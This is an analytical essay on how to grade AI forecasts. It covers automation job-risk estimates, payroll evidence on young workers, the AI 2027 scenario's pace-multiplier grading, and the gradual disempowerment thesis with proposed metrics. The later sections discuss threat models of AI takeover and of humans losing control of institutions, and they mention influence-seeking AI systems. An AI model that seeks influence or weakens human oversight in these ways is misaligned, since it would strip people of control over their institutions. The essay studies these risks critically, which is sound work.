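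Cashiers, one of the high-risk occupations, show why a job that can be automated may not disappear. Even if a machine can do everything a cashier does, a supermarket may keep its cashiers because their wages are low and the machine is expensive, because customers dislike the machine, or because a law restricts it. If the machine does replace cashiers and the savings let the chain cut prices and open more shops, the chain may employ more people in total. Frey and Osborne left these factors out of their estimate. PwC also left them out when it calculated its shares at risk, but it expected new jobs to offset the lost ones, so total employment would hardly change.

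The estimate that 47% of jobs are at risk is therefore compatible with employment rising, falling or staying the same. In Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, a critic of automation forecasts recalls that after 2013 journalists and policy writers warned of mass unemployment, which had not happened by 2020. This counts against the warnings, but it doesn't contradict the estimate that inspired them.

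The wording also makes the forecast hard to disprove. Frey and Osborne note that people can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only once computers have taken it over, at "some indeterminate point in the future". An automated job would therefore confirm the forecast, but a job that people still do would not refute it, because it could be automated later. Frey and Osborne had good reason to be cautious, since no data existed on technologies that companies had barely begun to use. But elsewhere the paper says that most transport workers are "likely to be substituted by computer capital", which is a much stronger claim than "at risk", and if it fails, the weaker claim can still be defended.

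The forecast contains 702 probabilities, so a date and a threshold would have made it unusually easy to grade. For example, if each probability had been the chance that machines would do at least 90% of an occupation's work by the end of 2033, graders could then check whether the probabilities were well calibrated and calculate a Brier score for the whole set.

### A 19% gap and its possible causes

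Employment figures avoid some of these problems because they record what happened to jobs, though not why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any one month. They divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

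Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the others. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

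Some of the evidence points towards AI. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Young people's employment also fell most in occupations where people mainly have the chatbot Claude carry out tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

But the same occupations differ in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Remote work is another possible explanation, since employers may find it harder to train beginners who work from home, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's (2026) data on remote work in each occupation. They compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time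 using firms with records since 2018, and adjusted for each rival explanation.

| Adjustment | Remaining shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a small part of it. Adjusting for education halves the gap. After all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

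It isn't clear that adjusting for education is right. If demand for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly avoids attributing that decline to AI. But AI may be replacing beginners because it is good at the knowledge people acquire through formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

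The timing is also ambiguous. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but the difference had returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it cannot have caused any decline that started earlier. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as an early warning and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

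Uncertainty about what caused the gap also makes the forecast waves harder to judge. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so if AI caused the gap, it has reached beginners in graduate occupations sooner than either forecast implied. If the cause was remote work or a general fall in demand for graduates, the gap is not evidence of the order in which AI takes over work.

A more direct method is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. This requires reliable records of which firms use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that firms choose whether to adopt. A company that already planned to hire fewer beginners might buy AI software to cover the work, and its records would look the same as those of a company that hired fewer beginners because it had bought the software.

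## AI 2027 and the grading of a dated scenario

Frey and Osborne predicted which jobs machines would take over first, as did PwC, but neither described the events that would lead from one wave to the next. A scenario forecast describes such events in a dated history of the future, where each event follows from earlier ones. The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a scenario in 2021 that runs to the end of 2026, so the dates of most of its predictions have now passed.

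### A future written one year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, assuming that each year's history had come true before writing the next. He explained that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events don't follow a story arranged in advance.

Each year in such a story is a prediction conditional on the years before it, so the probability of the whole story is a product:

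P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023, given 2022) × P(2024, given 2022 and 2023) × …

The chance that a staged forecast is right at every stage shrinks quickly as stages are added. A later grader found 35 predictions in the first three years of Kokotajlo's story, and even at 90% each, the chance of all 35 coming true would be about 2.5%. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. He asked anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021. This is fair because vague forecasts have fewer chances to be wrong. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that a vaguer story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

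Graders therefore have to judge a scenario statement by statement, which is harder when later events depend on earlier ones. In Kokotajlo's story, AI propaganda spreads in 2024 and helps to divide the internet by 2026. If the propaganda never spreads and the internet stays whole, the forecast for 2026 has failed, but whether propaganda on that scale would have divided the internet remains untested.

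### Five statements about society

The table gives verdicts, as of October 2026, on five statements in *What 2026 looks like*.

| Statement | Year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly to get help with things | 2026 | Right |
| Many people treat chatbots as friends | 2026 | Undecidable |
| AI-run fake grassroots campaigns boost much of the political content on sites such as Twitter and Reddit | 2024 | Probably wrong |
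| Most people mostly keep to one of four parts of the internet, each with its own censorship and propaganda | 2026 | Wrong |
| Automation costs some workers their jobs, much as it has many times before | 2026 | Right so far |

Kokotajlo wrote the statement about hundreds of millions of users more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users. Kokotajlo had found a figure of 10 million active chatbot users in China in 2021, so he was predicting very large growth, and he was right. The statement about friendship is harder to judge because "many" sets no threshold.

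The statement about propaganda also has no threshold, but the evidence leans against it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the expected rise in AI propaganda among the 2021 scenario's misses. An author also admitted that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", and Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this referred to the same scenario. However, the admission is about how well propaganda works, and the scenario also predicted how much of it there would be, which nobody has measured.

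Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's founding of Truth Social moved the internet slightly in the direction Kokotajlo described. But Americans on the left and the right still share the largest platforms, and the story's Christian network, with its own email, news and payment systems, has not appeared. China already had a separate, censored internet in 2021, so that part of the prediction required little foresight.

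The statement about jobs fits the American payroll data, in which total employment kept growing while employers hired fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. Anyone who expected AI to resemble earlier technologies would have predicted the same, so Kokotajlo gets little credit for it.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded the scenario's first three years. The grader counted 19 of the 35 predictions as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong (the published totals for the last two groups are each one too low). Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. These numbers are rough, because the grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after consulting Lifland. The grader also had the impression that the technical predictions had held up better than those about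 society. The five verdicts above suggest a similar divide, because Kokotajlo predicted the number of people using AI more accurately than its effect on their opinions.

Scott Alexander was more generous on Astral Codex Ten and considered almost everything right, but he is also a co-author of *AI 2027*. Two of the misses he lists are events that happened earlier than predicted. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, instead of 2024 as in the scenario. AI also beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. Progress on Diplomacy was thus about three times as fast as the scenario predicted, while the flood of propaganda has yet to arrive, so no single speed describes both.

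### What AI 2027 predicts about reliance on AI

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. The systems automate coding by early 2027, and by the end of that year they have led to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. Shorter passages throughout cover society's reliance on AI.

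The most precise of these passages concern the leading company's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve), which reaches $18 billion in late 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey had underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, so the scenario did better than an independent group on a quantity that was hard to predict. However, revenue mainly reflects adoption rather than dependence, since customers who pay for AI may be able to stop using it.

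In the scenario, AI personal assistants struggle to gain wide use in 2025, while coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, begin to change the programming profession. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026. Around the same time, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with OpenBrain. The real department announced a contract with OpenAI in June 2025, more than a year earlier. By July 2027 in the scenario, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. A poll could settle that prediction, which is not yet due.

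None of these statements has a probability attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the scenario. The authors also differed on how likely it was. According to AXRP, the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's list of rival predictions, another author called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness. He thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly, so he expected a slow 2025. The same result counted more against anyone who had treated the timeline as a median.

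### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with actual events. For each one, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real events as a fraction of the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the predicted speed.

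The predictions covered test scores, the computing power that companies use, their revenues and valuations, and how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so a plain average would have given that subject almost half the weight. The authors instead averaged the multipliers within each category and then across categories. This produced 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for using categories is sound, but other forecasters could reasonably have weighted the predictions differently and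 reported a much faster pace.

Averaging can also hide opposite results. In the comments on Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that the 80% score for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of schedule, with valuation, which was moving at 44% of the predicted speed. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, but the scenario had predicted this for June. Lifland added that valuations had since caught up, so the valuation score had changed a great deal within months.

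The most disputed number was the 17% for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, and that the 65% average hid how badly this part had done. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mostly been wrong about the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained elsewhere that when they wrote *AI 2027*, METR, which measures AI abilities, had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

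An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a low multiplier. Suppose the forecasters believed uplift was 1.30 in early 2025 and predicted 1.60 by the end of the year. They later learn that it was really 1.05 and has risen to 1.35. Uplift has grown by 0.30, as predicted, but measured from their original starting point it has grown by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted growth. The reply is therefore a reasonable account of the speed. But the forecasters had still overestimated how much AI was already helping, and any figure for uplift remains an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly.

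Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the descriptive passages in words and found most of them on schedule. They accepted the passages on personal assistants and on companies fitting AI agents into their work. The scenario had also mentioned agents used through workplace chat programs, but they saw no especially heavy use of that kind. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train AI models to follow written rules, was already true before publication and was an easy prediction. No independent judge took part, and a phrase such as "many companies" is vague enough that a sympathetic grader could easily mark it correct.

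### The August 2026 update

The authors later raised their estimate to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by early October.

Part of the change came from dropping predictions whose dates had passed, including those for test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Dropping them makes sense when estimating the current speed, but the disappointing score on the programming test still belongs in the scenario's overall record.

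The update also reported two failures that concern society. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. They called public salience, the prominence of AI in public opinion, their biggest predictive error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. But they suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

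A reader objected that the authors' impressions came disproportionately from people who already cared about AI. One author agreed that, other things being equal, people should trust the chosen survey over such impressions. He also suggested that the team should perhaps have left public salience out of the calculation, since public attention does not change how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the multiplier and made the predicted dates earlier. That is sensible when forecasting AI's abilities, but public opinion is part of what a forecast about society predicts, so it needs its own grade.

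### How a multiplier moves a date

The date in question is when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This definition comes close to describing reliance, but no company has had to make that choice, so the authors estimate the date from other measures.

To use the multiplier, they divide the predicted interval by the pace:

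Arrival = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

The scenario began in April 2025, and the calculation puts coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the predicted speed, the same progress would take 28 months (21/0.75), and at 60% it would take 35.

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | January 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
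| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 50% | 42 | October 2028 |
| 25% | 84 | April 2032 |

The date depends on how the 15 predictions are averaged. February's lowest average, 58%, puts it in April 2028, and the highest, 84%, puts it eleven months earlier, in May 2027.

The calculation also assumes a constant pace. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo gives the pace multiplier little weight in his own forecast. In the August update, he moved his date for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it and otherwise relied on a separate model.

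### When a late scenario counts as wrong

A pace multiplier can make any failed forecast look like a delay. If coding automation has not arrived after 42 months, the pace for that step is at most 21/42, or 50%. After 84 months it is at most 25%. The figure keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a forecaster can always say the forecast was only "off on timing".

The authors have a partial answer. They first check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and estimate a pace only if events are on track. They have also listed figures to watch at the end of 2026, including the $55 billion in revenue, a valuation of $2.5 trillion and an uplift of 1.9. They have revised their forecasts in response to evidence, moving their dates later during 2025 and slightly earlier in August 2026. Butler gave his readers nothing comparable. But the authors have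 not said how many misses would count as a different direction, or how slow the pace would have to be before they gave up the scenario.

A single multiplier also assumes that every part of the scenario slows down equally. Suppose the scenario predicts public alarm after 12 months and automated coding after 21, and the alarm shapes how the government responds to the coding systems. If opinion moves at half the predicted speed and the technology at full speed, the alarm comes after 24 months, three months too late to shape the initial response. The events have then happened in the wrong order, and the later chapters no longer follow from the earlier ones, even though the average pace of 75% suggests only a modest delay.

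Even a good record so far is little evidence about whether the most dramatic chapters will prove accurate. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect explosive progress and those who expect a slower, messier course don't disagree much about the years before very capable AI arrives. Lifland, who had by then co-written an article on common ground with proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology, expects useful evidence before that point but agrees that the evidence may not be obvious. He and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to predict with confidence whether the explosive phase would begin in 2027.

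The authors could remove much of the ambiguity by stating in advance the pace below which the scenario counts as refuted. With a minimum of 50%, coding automation would have to arrive by 1 October 2028. A lower minimum would give the scenario more time but make its claim weaker and harder to distinguish from rival forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If coding automation arrives in March 2028, that prediction may well have been right, yet by the multiplier *AI 2027* would be running at 60% of its predicted speed.

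Yes-or-no predictions need a separate grade. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, grades its predictions for the following twelve months as hits, partial hits or misses. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. By that standard the scenario's $500 billion valuation is a miss, because it came four months late. This is harsh on a forecast that was nearly right, and the multiplier is useful for recording the delay. But "China Wakes Up" was due in mid-2026 and should stay a miss even if China merges its AI projects in 2028. The prediction about AI friends could be graded the same way if the authors named a poll now and counted any result below 10% on 31 July 2027 as a miss.

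## Gradual disempowerment: turning an undated thesis into predictions

*AI 2027* attached dates to events, so graders could mark parts of it as late or wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has no dates to check. It argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI systems improve only step by step and never conspire against anyone. This thesis is a chain of causal claims, so the first task is to identify which of them evidence could disprove.

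### Why institutions serve people, and how that could end

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve human interests, though often badly. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. Institutions need people's work, money and cooperation, so those that neglect people too badly tend to fail. If AI supplies the work instead, this pressure weakens. The deliberate acts also become less effective, because a strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' jobs.

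US household spending makes up about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and companies gain less by making what ordinary people want. Competition speeds this up, since a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival.

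Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that destroyed its followers eventually disappeared too. AI that writes, recommends and consumes content could remove that limit. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or similar sources and can give its citizens less attention.

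In the last step, losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose wages collapse and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens now depend on the state for money, but the state no longer needs their taxes, which weakens them politically. Companies that profit from AI can also spend that money on lobbying and advertising against limits on its use. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

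Kulveit and colleagues build on two related accounts. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe as unmeasured values lost out. He also warned of AI systems that seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a single shock makes it collapse. On her account, societies should take longer and longer to recover from crises. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an economy that looks healthy throughout, so a lack of crises would count against Kasirzadeh's account but not against theirs.

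### Missing dates and thresholds

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retells the thesis in phases. Leaders who adopt AI succeed at first, and their competitors copy them. Later, company boards that overrule their AI systems see share prices fall, and officials find they don't understand the systems well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are drifting away from what people need appear only after that. The profile gives no dates for these phases, and its authors are "very uncertain" about how likely they are. The first phase also looks the same as the ordinary success of a useful technology.

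Kulveit and colleagues quote a related forecast that does have dates. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The dates are specific, but if the final stage happened, no one would be alive to confirm it. Kulveit and colleagues do not adopt Critch's figure.

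The lack of thresholds is an equally serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They give no figure for either, and they list the points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats that question and adds that even military AI, a much narrower subject, needs a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment.

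A numerical scale is not enough by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but don't specify how that influence is distributed. A society where a tenth of the people have full influence and the rest have none could have the same average score as one where everyone has a tenth of full influence.

People who expect the same events can also give very different probabilities of "doom" if their values differ. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the thesis, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that he puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values is gone. He said his figure would be only 5% or 10% if he considered a future of flourishing, competing successors to humanity valuable. A testable forecast has to define its outcome so that people with different values could check it.

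*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long institutions have before their decline becomes irreversible. Among other things, it assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity a year, which alone would halve capacity in about eight years. The paper also considers rates from 3% to 15%, at which halving would take from 23 years down to four, so dates from such a model depend mostly on the rate chosen. The 8% figure rests partly on studies of knowledge lost during outsourcing and of individual skills lost over months, neither of which measures how governments decline.

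### Metrics and the attempts to build them

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each domain. The right-hand column shows which of the four conditions (adoption, delegation, dependence and disempowerment) the metrics mainly capture.

| Domain | Proposed metrics | What they mainly capture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; spending by unsupervised AI | Delegation |
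| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Adoption |
| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Delegation, except for the last, which concerns disempowerment |

The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring what the thesis is about, but Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it. Other metrics need definitions too. To calculate AI's share of GDP, for example, statisticians must decide how much of a law firm's revenue to count if the firm drafts half its contracts with AI. The complexity of laws is meant to show whether people can still understand them, but tax codes were already hard to read before AI.

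Raymond Douglas, another co-author, called for work on a representative set of indicators in a follow-up post, Raymond D (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He wanted the set to make some allowance for important things that are hard to measure. He described this as the project he most wished he could do, but was making no effort to do.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud considered the underlying claims very hard to measure because someone must first define what it means for a group to want something. No edition of the index appears to have been published by October 2026. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, is online and is meant to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society,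 along with recent news. Its introduction warns that AI could become indispensable while human influence declines, but doesn't specify what level of any indicator would show that this had happened.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that is better documented but still only a concept. The paper follows a handbook that divides building an index into ten steps, and it covers the first, a theoretical framework. It recommends choosing the indicators through repeated rounds of expert surveys and interviews, and nothing has been measured yet. The index would compare how much power academics, civil society, technology companies and governments have over one another. It could show technology companies gaining power over governments, but it isn't designed to show all four groups losing power to AI systems.

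### Heavy use is not lost influence

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If programmers have AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be building more of what they want. The share of code written by AI would be the same in both cases. This objection applies to most of the metrics in the table.

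The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and people's own reports of whether they feel disempowered. Interviews can reveal why people accept an AI system's advice, which adoption figures can't. Self-reports are easy to collect, but people may feel in control of a system that is steering them, or feel powerless for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers have also looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with the chatbot Claude, but those conversations show how individuals use AI, not whether they can still influence a government.

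Another suggestion is to test the people who supervise AI by sending them errors they should catch. Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on welfare claims and officials approve them. Auditors slip in 50 wrong decisions, and the officials catch 40. Two years later, they catch only 15 of a similar set. The officials still sign every decision, but their approval has become closer to a formality. Counting AI drafts or signatures would not reveal this change.

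A commenter on the post points out that such tests concentrate on errors that are easy to plant. They can also miss failures caused by the institution, such as when an official notices an error but does nothing for fear of legal liability, or reports it to a department that takes months to respond. Auditors could therefore record how many planted errors the office corrects within, say, 30 days. If officials catch 15 of the 50 but the office corrects only five, human control over these decisions is much weaker than one would infer from the catch rate.

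### One prediction for each domain

A prediction tests the thesis only if a rival account implies a different outcome. One such account is that AI is a normal technology and institutions will adopt it slowly enough to adapt. Raymond D lists others, including the view that prosperity will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. All the thresholds below are illustrative.

**The state.** Kim and colleagues borrow from the political scientist Robert Dahl the idea that one actor's power over another includes how far it changes the probability of the other's actions. Applied to voters and public spending, this gives a simple measure:

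Responsiveness = P(spending change adopted, given that most voters want it) − P(spending change adopted, given that most voters oppose it)

A government that adopts 60% of the changes most voters want and 20% of the changes most voters oppose has a responsiveness of 0.40, the difference between the two rates. The thesis implies that responsiveness will fall as the state needs its citizens' labour and taxes less. A forecaster could predict that if the share of a country's revenue that comes from taxes on people's work and spending falls by a quarter, its responsiveness will drop within ten years by at least 0.10 more than in countries without such a fall. Somebody who thinks elections are enough to keep governments attentive would expect no difference.

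Oil revenue allows a preliminary test today because it also frees governments from relying on taxpayers. Raymond D suggests studying Norway as a state that did not become a rentier state. If established democracies with large oil revenues are generally as responsive as others, the analogy with AI revenue is much weaker. Responsiveness is an imperfect measure, however, because a government could use AI to change what voters want and then give it to them. Responsiveness would stay high while voters lost influence.

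**The economy.** Kulveit and colleagues expect people's spending power to decline with labour's share of income, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. This suggests that if labour's share of a country's GDP falls by ten percentage points, household spending will fall by at least five percentage points of GDP within the following decade, even if households grow richer in absolute terms. Someone who expects people to live comfortably on dividends or state benefits would instead predict that household spending stays near its old share. A boom in data-centre construction could also lower that share for a few years, so the prediction requires the fall to persist after the boom ends.

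The prediction about the economy would fail if household spending held up, even if state benefits were the reason. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people had merely become dependent on the state. That might be true, but it would be a claim about politics, which the responsiveness measure would have to support.

**Culture.** The thesis implies that as AI systems choose more of the content that spreads, what is popular will drift away from what people value on reflection. Researchers could ask a panel of readers and viewers, a week after they saw something, whether they were glad to have seen it, and then measure how closely these ratings correlate with each item's reach. The thesis predicts that the correlation will weaken most on platforms where AI both makes and selects the content. Someone who sees AI as just another creative tool would expect no such pattern, because human audiences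 would still decide what succeeds.

Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example of culture that machines help to preserve. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later AI models trained on this text could easily imitate Sydney. But the example also shows people noticing a pattern they disliked and acting against it, since AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

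### Jedlička's objection: people resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks the thesis largely leaves out this kind of reaction. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes the risk worse. In their scenarios, lost influence leads to further losses, and hardly anyone successfully fights back. Jedlička considers this unlikely given how people have reacted to disruptive technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

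A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let *L* be the share of human influence already lost, *r* the rate at which losses cause further losses, and *c* the rate at which resistance reverses them:

*L* next year = *L* × (1 + *r* − *c*)

Suppose people have lost 5% of their influence and *r* is 10% a year. Without resistance, the loss reaches 50% in about 24 years. If *c* is 4%, it takes about 40 years, and if *c* is 12%, the loss shrinks. Jedlička in effect objects that *c* is zero in the scenarios.

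Kulveit and colleagues had addressed part of Jedlička's objection before he made it. They considered whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, but argued that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. In the model, *c* therefore falls as *L* rises. They also propose countermeasures, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, and believe that intervention is still possible. It is too strong to say that they treat people as mere onlookers, although Jedlička is right that successful resistance plays little part in their scenario.

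Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works, so they don't settle the dispute. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The two sides disagree about whether resistance becomes less effective as AI spreads. Researchers could list strikes, campaigns and lawsuits that seek limits on AI, and calculate the share that win a binding limit still in force three years later. The thesis implies that this share will fall, especially where governments have automated their police and administration, whereas Jedlička's account gives no reason to expect that.

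Jedlička's own position is also hard to refute. He writes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, seemingly "out of the blue". Even decades without serious resistance would therefore not prove him wrong.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because people react to it. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills to do it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. If medical students avoid radiology because they have read that AI will replace radiologists, hospitals may become dependent on AI partly because of the forecast.

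A self-defeating forecast provokes action that stops it from coming true. Jedlička thinks that predictions of runaway AI progress could do this by mobilising people to slow or stop the technology. Warnings about disempowerment are usually meant to be self-defeating, which makes them hard to grade. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that officials will be approving AI decisions without effective checks by 2035. Her warning persuades parliament to pass a law, and the checks remain effective. Her Brier score is 0.49, the same as if the danger had never existed. She may deserve credit for the law, but a forecaster who had been wrong about the danger could also claim that her warning averted it.

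She can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if nobody acts, in the form "if no countermeasure X, then Y". For example, she could write, "In countries that have no law by the end of 2030 requiring regular tests of officials who approve AI decisions on welfare claims, those officials will catch fewer than half of planted errors in 2035." If officials in such countries catch half or more, she was wrong. Countries that pass the law don't count towards her score. Independent researchers would have to run the 2035 test, since countries without the law wouldn't require it.

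The forecaster should define the countermeasure as precisely as the outcome, or she could excuse any failed forecast by pointing to some new guideline or training course. The definition should also require enforcement, so that an unenforced law doesn't count. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

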